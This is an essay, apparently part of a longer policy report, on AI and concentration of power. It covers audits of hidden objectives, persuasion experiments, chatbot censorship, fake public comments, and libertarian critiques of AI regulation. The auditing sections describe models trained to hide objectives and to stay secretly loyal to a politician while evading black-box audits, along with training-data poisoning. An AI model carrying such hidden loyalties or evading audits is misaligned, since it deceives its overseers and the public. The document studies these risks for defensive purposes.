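The plot is much more likely to fail if these checks are independent. Suppose it faces four checks, each with a 50% chance of catching it. If the checks are independent, the plot gets past all of them one time in 16. If all four rely on the same test, it gets past them half the time.

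### Can auditors find a hidden objective?

Researchers have begun to measure this by making models with hidden objectives and having auditors look for them. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models that each had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty, and had learned not to admit it. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts with conversation alone and 58% with its best tool, which automatically tried a wide variety of prompts.

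Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. Using conversation alone, the investigator found a model's preoccupation with animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts, but found excessive deference to users in only 17 of 64. Tools that examine a model's internal activity helped with some of the easier models, but did worse overall than the best questioning tools. Models trained more thoroughly not to confess were harder to audit, and the best tools gave little advantage on the hardest group.

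In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) studied a case closer to the coup scenario. They made small models that were secretly loyal to one politician. In about 70% of test conversations where a user held extreme views and acting on them would help the politician, the models encouraged the user to act. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. Until they knew which politician was involved, all five of their standard techniques found nothing, even when they knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. Once they knew the politician, asking the model about its loyalty worked in 10% to 17% of attempts on the three main models.

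An auditor could try every likely combination of politician and trigger. With 50 politicians and 20 triggers, there are 1,000 combinations, so at 20 conversations each the audit would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger think this approach would take too much computing even for a moderately long list, but a government might reasonably disagree, because 20,000 conversations is not many for a model that is going to control weapons. The auditors would still have to think of the right trigger and deal with false alarms. When auditors built both the politician and the trigger into their tests, the smallest model with no secret loyalty gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations.

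Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read samples of the data and rate how worrying each conversation was. When an eighth of the data was corrupt, five of the seven conversations rated most worrying came from the corrupt part. When only about 3% was corrupt, one of three did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. These are tiny samples, and Lamerton and Roger warn that a more sophisticated attacker might disguise the data. Auditors would also need access to the data, which the plotter controls in the scenario above.

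Both experiments used models much weaker than the best ones of late 2026. A stronger investigator would probably find more, but a stronger target might recognise the test. Lamerton and Roger suggest examining the models' internal activity next, because earlier researchers had caught some deceptive models with simple measurements of it. Sheshadri and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that such measurements will be enough by themselves.

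### Objections

Armed forces often adopt new technology slowly. The United States chose a company to build the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was not ready for combat until 2015. Davidson and colleagues argue that competition could still lead armies to deploy AI before they have proper safeguards. There is some evidence of haste. Banerjee and Aarne report that the potential value of the American defence department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. But much of this work is in areas such as logistics and intelligence analysis, where software does not replace combat troops. Slow adoption would delay a military takeover most, and would do less to delay an elected leader who automates the civil service.

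Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety suppose. The argument concerns rogue AI that overthrows governments by force. It is weaker when applied to human plotters, who may already command troops or hold high office.

Courts, opposition parties and loyal officers could also use rival AI systems to expose a plot or repair the damage from hacking, if several companies had similar models. This defence would work well against plotters who depend on cleverer strategy but poorly against those who already control weapons, because opponents who had only an AI model could not stop tanks.

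To prevent coups, governments have long divided their armed forces between rival organisations, such as an army and a national guard, so that neither can easily seize power alone. Scholars call this counterbalancing. Sahoo and Shenk propose a similar arrangement for computing, in which no single group of AI systems could block every means of recovery. This would work only if the systems were really different. If the army and the national guard used the same model, a secret loyalty in that model could turn both against the government.

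AI models may refuse illegal orders, as some soldiers do. Developers already train models to refuse certain requests, but a government may pressure a company whose limits it dislikes, as the Department of War did when it threatened Anthropic. Torges expects commanders to accept safeguards against hackers, which protect their control, but to resist safeguards that check their own orders. A model also has to distinguish illegal orders from legal ones, and an elected leader may take many steps that are lawful or that no court has yet ruled on. Refusing everyone's orders wouldn't solve the problem, because it would help whichever side moved first.

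Anyone who relies on AI to seize power may lose it to a misaligned AI. Like the auditors, plotters would have no reliable way to check whether a model was loyal to them. It might serve a foreign intelligence service or the engineer who trained it, or it might have aims that nobody chose. This could deter a cautious plotter, but people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of failure. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 attempts between 1950 and 2010, about half of which failed.

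## Can AI manufacture public consent?

A leader with public support does not need a coup. The American journalist Walter Lippmann, who wrote propaganda leaflets for the US Army in 1918, described "the manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He argued that people know most of the world only through "the pictures in our heads". Other people supply many of those pictures, and whoever controls the supply can often get the public to agree.

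Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky took up the phrase in *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), a book about the news media in the United States, which has no official news censor. They argued that owners, advertisers, official sources, organised complaints and anti-communism all filter the news. In 1984 Polish secret policemen murdered the priest Jerzy Popiełuszko. By Herman and Chomsky's count, the New York Times gave his murder more coverage than the murders of 100 priests, nuns and other religious workers in Latin America, a disparity editors could produce without printing anything false.

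AI could help manufacture consent in three ways. A chatbot can argue people into a new opinion. Whoever controls an assistant can decide what it tells people and what it leaves out. And a propagandist can use AI to invent people with a given opinion, so that real people misjudge what everyone else thinks.

### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far, with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model that was trying to change their mind, then rated the statement again. The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group.

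Conversation persuaded people more than text alone. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, while a conversation with the same model moved people by 10.5. A month after people talked with another OpenAI model, GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

The researchers also measured what made a model more persuasive:

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
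|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained differently after the initial training | 3.5 |
| An open-weight model that picks the most persuasive of 12 or more possible replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much compute in training (an estimate) | 1.6 |
| Information about the person it is talking to | 0.4 |

Personal information hardly made the AI more persuasive in these experiments, although people often fear an AI that knows their weaknesses. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people, since a large Llama model told to make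 things up made more false claims but was no more persuasive. It's more likely that people were persuaded because they couldn't check 25 claims in nine minutes.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned voters in real elections to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates, to test whether it could change their views of the candidates. In the 2024 American presidential race, a model arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and a model arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the models moved opposing voters by about 10 points. These effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

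Two more studies make these results harder to dismiss. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, and found the AI more persuasive. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizeable effects on both people's beliefs and their actions, including whether they signed real petitions.

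But researchers arranged the conversations in all these experiments. Nature Asia (2025) pointed out that participants in Lin and colleagues' studies knew the AI would try to persuade them. Outside a study, people can choose to talk about something else.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot that could do most of what ChatGPT does, including searching the web and writing code, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, the researchers secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users kept an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at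 the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, these effects would amount to about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The 1-point estimate is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero.

The comparison slightly favors the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the hidden remarks were weeks old. But if that effect had faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in Britain, about 0.14 standard deviations would have remained after a month, still four times the effect of the hidden remarks.

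The chatbot seldom had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more chances. Its remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances received over twice as many persuasive remarks as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

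Some users noticed something was wrong. They rated the chatbot slightly more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that tried this could therefore lose customers, although users did not use the chatbot significantly less during the experiment.

Even this experiment differed somewhat from ordinary life. Velez and colleagues paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them. But they gave the chatbot only written instructions, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive. They also chose a subject on which few people have firm opinions, and they expect hidden persuasion to have even less effect in a prominent election.

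Subtle bias worked better when users were already discussing the subject. In an earlier part of the study, the researchers paid people to talk with the chatbot about social media and told it to present social media more favourably to some of them. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So people who ask an assistant about politics may be fairly easy to influence, but such conversations are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for one week in September 2026, when 5.75% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked for advice on how to vote.

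A small effect could still decide a close election. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. One percent of those votes is about 60,000. A company that could shift that many votes could sometimes choose between two nearly tied candidates, but it could not make the public accept a policy that most people hated.

### What assistants leave out

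Velez and colleagues' chatbot had to say something to persuade anyone, which gave users a chance to notice the attempt. Omissions are harder to notice, especially for someone who has never heard of the missing fact.

China's government has gone furthest in controlling what chatbots say. Its 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A 2024 technical standard requires developers to test their models on at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. Developers must also test 500 questions that a model should answer, including some about China's political system, and the model may refuse no more than 5%. The aim is a chatbot that talks readily about Chinese politics but avoids what the government forbids.

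*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu, 2026) compares Chinese and foreign models' responses to 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of them and Baidu's refused 32%, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models also gave shorter and less accurate answers. They censored more than American models even in English, so censored Chinese websites in the training data probably don't fully explain the difference. Some Chinese models are open-weight, so other developers can retrain them to answer, but most people in China use the official versions.

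The American government has used its buying power to influence what AI models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", requiring agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order singled out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that distorts AI. It is far weaker than China's rules, because it covers only what the government buys and lets companies meet part of the requirement by disclosing the instructions they give their models. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same cautious model, and officials would still have to decide which answers are neutral.

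State officials have tried to influence chatbots too. In the same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, demanded information from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. He complained that chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. A company might well decide it is safer for its chatbot not to rank presidents at all.

Private owners can also control what an assistant says. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed almost at once because the remarks were out of place. They would have found it much harder to notice Grok becoming slightly less willing to criticise xAI.

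### Fake public opinion

Propagandists can also deceive people about what others believe. Someone who thinks the whole country supports a government may keep quiet about opposing it, much as officers may join a coup because they think it has already succeeded. Such deception does not require AI. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of them, and a college student on the other side produced 7.7 million.

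AI makes fake supporters cheaper and more varied, but it has not yet made them very effective. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) described two campaigns that had used ChatGPT, one Russian and one Iranian. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers. Their AI-written comments on social media, however, attracted few likes, views or replies, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

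The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local employees apparently did honest research without knowing who paid them. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles in the Second World War. After a Polish news outlet reported on one event, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering Poland.

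AI did only a minority of the work in the Russian campaign. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and some reports took credit for events the operators had not caused. This makes the reports poor evidence of the campaign's influence, so OpenAI checked their claims separately. Its investigators could trace articles and official denials, but they could not measure how many people changed their minds. They also saw only the operators they had caught. A more careful group could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where OpenAI could not observe its use.

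Fake opinion might do the most harm where officials have few other ways to learn what the public wants. In a national election, voters still cast secret ballots and fake people cannot vote. But a planning board or a regulator may judge public opinion by the comments it receives. OpenAI reported in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) that accounts probably based in China had used its models to write comments on American arguments about technology and data centres. If enough comments are fake, officials may begin to ignore the real ones too.

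### When does persuasion become control?

An experiment in which one person talks with one persuader leaves out competing persuaders. In a real campaign, Harris's supporters and Trump's supporters would both use AI, and each side would win back much of what the other gained. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that both sides could afford persuasive AI. They made a small open-weight model at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o by having it choose its most persuasive replies. But they warn that the best training methods could give powerful organisations an advantage in shaping opinion.

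Control of the assistants themselves would be harder for rivals to match. Suppose an assistant can move its users' votes by one percentage point, and 80% of voters use the same one. Its owner could then move the national vote by 0.8 points. Now suppose five companies each serve 16% of voters, and three lean one way and two the other. The overall effect would be only 0.16 points. If a government could make all five lean the same way, the effect would again be 0.8 points.

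Having many competing AI companies protects people only when those companies are free to disagree. In China, Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot compete fiercely for users, but the same government limits what all their chatbots may say.

A monopoly would also limit what people could find out. Someone who hears a biased argument from one assistant can check it with another assistant or a newspaper, but checking does not help if every source leaves out the same fact. Experiments such as Velez and colleagues' cannot measure this because the participants still had newspapers, friends and other chatbots. The small effect they found is reassuring about one company secretly changing its assistant's instructions in an open society, but it is little evidence about a country where the government controls every assistant for 20 years.

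### Elections that continue but stop mattering

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at the AI research organisation Forethought, imagines a future in which the United States still holds elections, but small groups within the parties choose the candidates with the help of biased AI systems run by big technology companies. The candidates therefore approve of what those companies are doing, and nobody needs to rig the vote or win many arguments.

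In the future Hadshar describes, nobody has a job, so voters depend on the state and choose whichever candidate offers the best handouts. They are happy to go along with this because they are getting rich. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and shape what people believe about issues such as whether AI deserves rights. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that people who had fought for decades to get the vote would be outraged to lose it. Hadshar agreed, but does not expect them to lose it. She thinks elections would have little effect on the decisions that matter most.

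The scenario combines mild persuasion with the loss of bargaining power that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it requires several things to go wrong at once. American voters choose most party nominees in primaries, so a popular critic of the technology companies could run without the approval of party officials. Voters would also have to lose interest in war, immigration and abortion, although many people care about these regardless of their income. And the oligarchs would have to avoid quarrels in which one of them appeals to the public for help.

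Hadshar answers some of this by arguing that people may lose the ability to understand what is happening, because events move too fast or because powerful people deliberately confuse them. This is plausible, but no experiment has tested it. She says she would not be very concerned about extreme power concentration if AI stayed at its current level, so the small effects of today's chatbots do not refute her. Given those small effects, though, anyone who finds the scenario likely is relying mainly on a forecast about automation.

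### Oversight or competition?

People who want oversight can point out that users in the study by Velez and colleagues could not see the instruction shaping their chatbot's answers, and that many never suspected there was one. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot says, so independent auditors could regularly ask every major assistant the same political questions and look for changes. Such audits would probably have caught Grok's behaviour and would catch much of China's censorship. They would work less well against a company that gave different answers to different users, because auditors cannot read everyone's conversations.

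Libertarians can accept all of these findings and still conclude that the state is the greater danger. The secret campaign barely moved opinion, and the customers it annoyed could go elsewhere, but Chinese users cannot escape their government's rules by switching from DeepSeek to Baidu. A regulator that could punish manipulative chatbots would also have to define manipulation. Patel gives the example of officials calling a model manipulative because it criticised the president's tariffs, which resembles Bailey's complaint about a ranking of presidents.

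The effect of oversight therefore depends on the overseer's powers. Auditors who can only publish their findings would strengthen competition by giving users a reason to switch assistants, while an agency that can refuse a licence could push every assistant in the same direction. But publishing findings would achieve little if the company had no serious rivals for users to switch to.

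## What is the libertarian case against central control of technology?

Libertarians doubt that an AI regulator would know enough to do its job well, or that it would stick to the job. Economists, historians and lawyers developed most of the libertarian arguments in earlier disputes over planned economies, trucking licences and encryption software. Someone who rejects one of these arguments can still accept the others, and the arguments don't all support the same policy.

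### Hayek: officials cannot know enough

The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek opposed socialists who wanted the government to plan the economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that much useful knowledge consists of short-lived facts about particular times and places, such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamers are about to sail half empty. Nobody can send all of this knowledge to a central office, because the facts keep changing and statistics lump together things that differ in ways that matter. So Hayek wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot".

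People learn from prices what they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and thousands of manufacturers use less of it, though hardly any of them know why the price rose.

The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* applies this to AI. Companies learn from billions of queries and millions of corrections, far more information than any oversight board could gather. A company whose product misleads or harms people has to fix it or lose customers. This pressure works best when users can see the harm. In the eight-week experiment on hidden persuasion, many users never suspected that their chatbot had instructions to change their minds.

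A more serious objection is that Hayek was writing about how to run an economy, and banning a hazard takes much less knowledge. An official can forbid a factory to dump arsenic in a river without knowing what everyone downstream does with the water. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best command of scientific knowledge, and whether a model can help someone make a virus is mostly a scientific question. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he had also accepted laws against poisonous substances as fully compatible with competition.

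Libertarians can reply that the hazard is hard to separate from everything else a model does. A model that helps a criminal find a flaw in a hospital's software can also help the hospital find it first, and officials do not know which hospitals need that help. This is a good argument against banning whole models, but a weak one against merely having companies test their models for dangerous knowledge of biology.

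AI may also undermine Hayek's premise. His planner had only statistics, but an AI system could read the shipper's messages and find the half-empty steamers itself. To do this, it would need access to everybody's messages, so a planner who solved Hayek's problem this way would have built the surveillance state that libertarians fear.

### Higgs: emergency powers outlast emergencies

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the American economic historian Robert Higgs argued that the federal government grew in the twentieth century mainly because of the two world wars and the Great Depression. In each crisis the public wanted action and the government took new powers. It gave up some of them afterwards, but never all. Higgs called this a ratchet effect, after the tool that turns in only one direction.

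The argument assumes that people in a crisis accept powers they would normally refuse, and that some people then have reasons to keep those powers. Higgs's *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* describes an emergency as a free-for-all in which opportunists inside and outside the government push their own plans. In March 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country under the Trading with the Enemy Act, which Congress had passed in 1917 for the war against Germany.

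The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, has had a similar history. In 2023 President Joe Biden used it to make companies report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but that did not reverse the ratchet, because the law remained in place and his own officials used it to threaten Anthropic a year later.

Economists have had trouble finding the ratchet in spending data. Holcombe (1993), in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?*, examined American federal spending since 1800. After allowing for war-related spending and for how closely each year's budget tends to resemble the last, he could clearly identify ratchets only for the First World War and the Depression. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), points out that Sweden has one of the largest governments in the developed world, though it avoided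 both world wars and had a fairly mild depression.

In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, Higgs wants economists to look at the scope and power of government as well as its spending. That is reasonable, because a power to block AI training would hardly show up in a budget. But it also makes the theory harder to test, because power is much harder to measure than spending.

Some emergency powers do end. The section of the Patriot Act that the US government had used to collect Americans' phone records expired in March 2020, over 18 years after the attacks that prompted it. It expired because Congress had given it an end date and did not renew it. Someone who accepts Higgs's argument could therefore support an emergency AI law that expires unless Congress renews it.

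### Stigler: industries acquire their regulators

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. He started from the fact that only the state may lawfully coerce people. An industry can use this power to keep out competitors, which it often prefers to a subsidy because a subsidy would attract new firms to share it. Each firm gains a lot from this protection, while each customer loses too little to make a political fight worthwhile.

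The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a new major airline since it was created in 1938. Would-be truckers were filing more than 5,000 applications a year for licences to carry goods between states, while the number of licensed carriers fell. In the early 1930s Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if they served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railways.

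Stigler also compared truck weight limits across the states. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks, and where railway journeys were long, so that trucks were less of a threat to the railways. But states with better roads also allowed heavier four-wheel trucks, as a legislature would if it simply wanted to protect its roads. The public interest may therefore partly explain the limits.

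Suppose the law requires a licence to train AI models, which costs $10 million a year in lawyers, tests and paperwork. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with $10 million would spend everything. The large company might support the law because it burdens smaller competitors more, even if its executives also sincerely fear AI.

The main weakness of Stigler's theory is its claim to hold "as a rule". A commentary in ProMarket, a publication on competition and regulation, lists this overclaim as the first of five weaknesses in Stigler's article. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980, although the trucking companies and their union wanted to keep the old system. If they had controlled their regulator, they should have been able to keep it. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that the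 evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

Libertarians can give up Stigler's claim that regulation "as a rule" serves the industry it regulates and still have a useful argument. The abuses Stigler found mostly came from control over who may enter an industry or what firms may charge. Established firms have much less to gain from capturing a law that makes every AI company publish its safety tests than from capturing one that restricts who may train a model.

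### Computing as property, code as speech

Hayek, Higgs and Stigler were concerned with how governments perform, but other libertarians think people have a right to compute even if a government would regulate well. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends a minimal state that protects people from force, theft and fraud, enforces contracts and does little else. On this view, someone who buys chips and electricity and harms nobody may run whatever program they like.

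Writers applied these ideas to the internet in the 1990s. *Cyberspace and the American Dream*, a 1994 manifesto by Esther Dyson and three others, argued that the government should define property rights online and otherwise mostly stay out. In 1996 John Perry Barlow published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace*, which put freedom of speech first and denied that governments had any authority online.

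American courts accepted part of the argument about speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. The government classed such software as a munition and told him to get a licence. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the text that programmers write, is speech. A federal appeals court reached the same conclusion in another encryption case, *Junger v. Daley*, in 2000.

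But code also does things, and the law can restrict what it does. In 2001 another appeals court agreed that code is speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted the program's function. A model's trained parameters are even further from ordinary speech, since programmers read each other's source code but nobody reads billions of numbers to learn what their author thinks. Property rights also have limits, such as the rule that people may not fill their own flats with dynamite.

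Libertarians do not have to claim that these rights are absolute. Treating computing as a right rather than a privilege means that the government has to show a particular use is dangerous before restricting it, instead of the user having to show it is safe. A few American states have begun to put the burden of proof on the government in right-to-compute laws.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) is the standard defence of laws that allow new technologies by default and deal with problems as they appear. Thierer opposes the precautionary principle, which in its strict form requires inventors to prove that a technology is safe before anyone may use it.

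Thierer assumes that nobody can foresee most of a technology's uses or dangers, so people have to learn by trial and error. His favourite example is the internet. In the 1990s Americans could start a website without asking permission, and a 1996 law protected them from most lawsuits over what their users posted. The Daily Economy adds that officials have an incentive to be cautious, because people blame a regulator for an accident but never see the company that didn't start or the medicine that arrived late.

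Regulators have sometimes been right to wait. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence of its safety. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies in other countries. The investor Balaji Srinivasan argues that the FDA has nevertheless caused more deaths through delay than it has prevented, and the thalidomide case alone can't show whether he is right.

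Trial and error also requires that people can survive the error and undo it. A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot, but nobody can recall an engineered virus, or an open-weight model once people have copied it. Thierer accepts some precaution when a harm is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, so he and his opponents disagree less about the principle than about what counts as immediate. He wants strong evidence of danger before the government acts, while people who fear superintelligence think such evidence may arrive too late.

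### Peter Thiel and the world state

Peter Thiel goes further than Thierer, because he thinks that fear of catastrophe is itself the most likely road to tyranny. Thiel co-founded PayPal and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies, police forces and intelligence agencies. He expresses the argument through the Antichrist, the false saviour of Christian prophecy, but it does not depend on religion. In an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, he reasoned roughly as follows:

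1. Since 1945 people have had good reason to fear that technology could destroy the world.
2. People who are frightened enough will accept powers that they would otherwise reject.
3. One country cannot stop a technology that other countries keep developing, so the powers have to be global.
4. A global authority would have to watch everybody who might build the technology. For AI, Thiel thinks, this means monitoring "every keystroke everywhere".
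5. Nobody could check such an authority or escape from it, so it would become tyrannical.

Thiel developed this from two novels of the early 1900s in which a charming leader takes over the world. Neither author could explain why people would submit, and Thiel thinks nuclear weapons gave them a reason. He cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that if a future invention made mass destruction easy, preventing disaster might require global governance and extremely effective policing. Bostrom was exploring a hypothesis, and he discussed the danger that despots would misuse the surveillance such policing would involve.

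Thiel grants that AI is dangerous but thinks stopping it would be more dangerous, because people in an economy that does not grow fight over what there is and end up with a more autocratic government. Japan has remained a democracy despite very slow growth since the early 1990s, but it is only a partial test of his claim because its economy has still grown.

The history of nuclear weapons is a fair test of the second and third steps. In 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control dangerous nuclear work everywhere, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan. Fear of nuclear war later led to treaties and inspections, but nothing like a world state. Thiel could answer that no government in 1946 had the means to watch everyone, and that AI now provides them.

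He is less convincing when he says that people should worry more about a world state than about a catastrophe because nobody worries about a world state. That neglect may be a reason to study the danger, but it doesn't make the danger more likely.

Thiel gave four private lectures on the subject in San Francisco in autumn 2025. Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* found them "surprisingly libertarian" and close to Higgs's ideas, though Thiel never mentioned Higgs. Thiel called Bostrom, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist". He saw early signs of a world state in tax treaties, sanctions and the tracking of payments. He thought the United States was the natural candidate both to create such a state and to resist it.

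Reason also noted where Thiel disagrees with libertarians. He mocked "lame libertarian abstractions" and praised the Cold War CIA for acting as a rogue agency. That praise is hard to reconcile with a fear of unchecked power, since a rogue agency ignores the rest of its government.

Critics have since concentrated on Thiel's interests. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* that Thiel's Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate him. e-flux's *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* objects that Thiel attacks world government while promoting private intelligence companies inside the state. Neither point refutes the five steps, because an argument can be sound even when it suits the person making it. But Palantir's software would be useful to the kind of state Thiel describes.

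Lichtenberg also objects that the religious language prevents debate. If people who want to regulate AI are said to be serving the Antichrist, nobody can discuss in good faith whether a particular rule is sensible. The secular version of the argument avoids this problem because anyone can ask whether a rule requires global enforcement or monitoring of everyone. Many AI laws require neither.

Thiel has become more combative. In Nashville in September and October 2026, he accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using the unpopularity of AI to gain popularity. Tuddenham (2026) notes in *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* that Thiel is increasingly at odds with the people who build AI, because Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk have all backed a slower pace.

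### Disagreements among libertarians

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 plan for AI, thinks many libertarians have chosen a bad strategy. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he describes himself as part libertarian and part conservative. He says he opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", including rules on misinformation and algorithmic discrimination, taxes to protect jobs, and any pause in development. He makes one exception, for catastrophic misuse, such as a cyberattack that disables hospitals, banks and power plants.

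One of Ball's reasons is that defence is a basic purpose of the state. Another is that companies have too little incentive to prevent a disaster that would cost more than they are worth. He imagines someone using an Anthropic model in an attack that does $5 trillion of damage, when Anthropic is worth $800 billion. If releasing the model carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of such an attack, the expected damage would be $5 billion, but the company could expect to lose at most $800 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would prevent the attack, although the public would gain five times that much.

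Ball's most practical reason is that the state will get involved anyway. He expects national security officials to try to keep the best AI for themselves once they understand what it can do, which he calls "the ultimate dystopia". Libertarians who deny the danger will have no influence over the rules when that happens. Ball would rather give the state a narrow role now, with private institutions between it and the AI companies. He borrows from Cowen, who wants governments to have "some control, and the feeling of control, but not too much control".

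Stigler would have asked who would pay these institutions. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate their mortgage bonds, and the agencies gave top ratings to many bonds that later failed. Ball is sceptical that AI itself might kill or enslave humanity, so his exception does not cover misalignment. Yet his point about incentives applies there too, because a company could not pay for a disaster whether its AI caused it alone or a criminal used the AI to cause it.

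An article in The Daily Economy argues for leaving most harms to existing law and the courts, which can learn from real cases. Ball dislikes this too, because he does not want judges and juries second-guessing how companies design their algorithms. His $5 trillion example also shows a limit of lawsuits, which deter only harms that a company can afford to pay for. A law could make AI companies buy insurance, as the United States has done with nuclear power stations since 1957, but even the nuclear scheme caps what the industry has to pay.

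Courts are not automatically the more libertarian choice either. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business* argues that who makes the rules (regulators, courts or private bodies) matters less than whether power is centralised and whether anyone can contest it.

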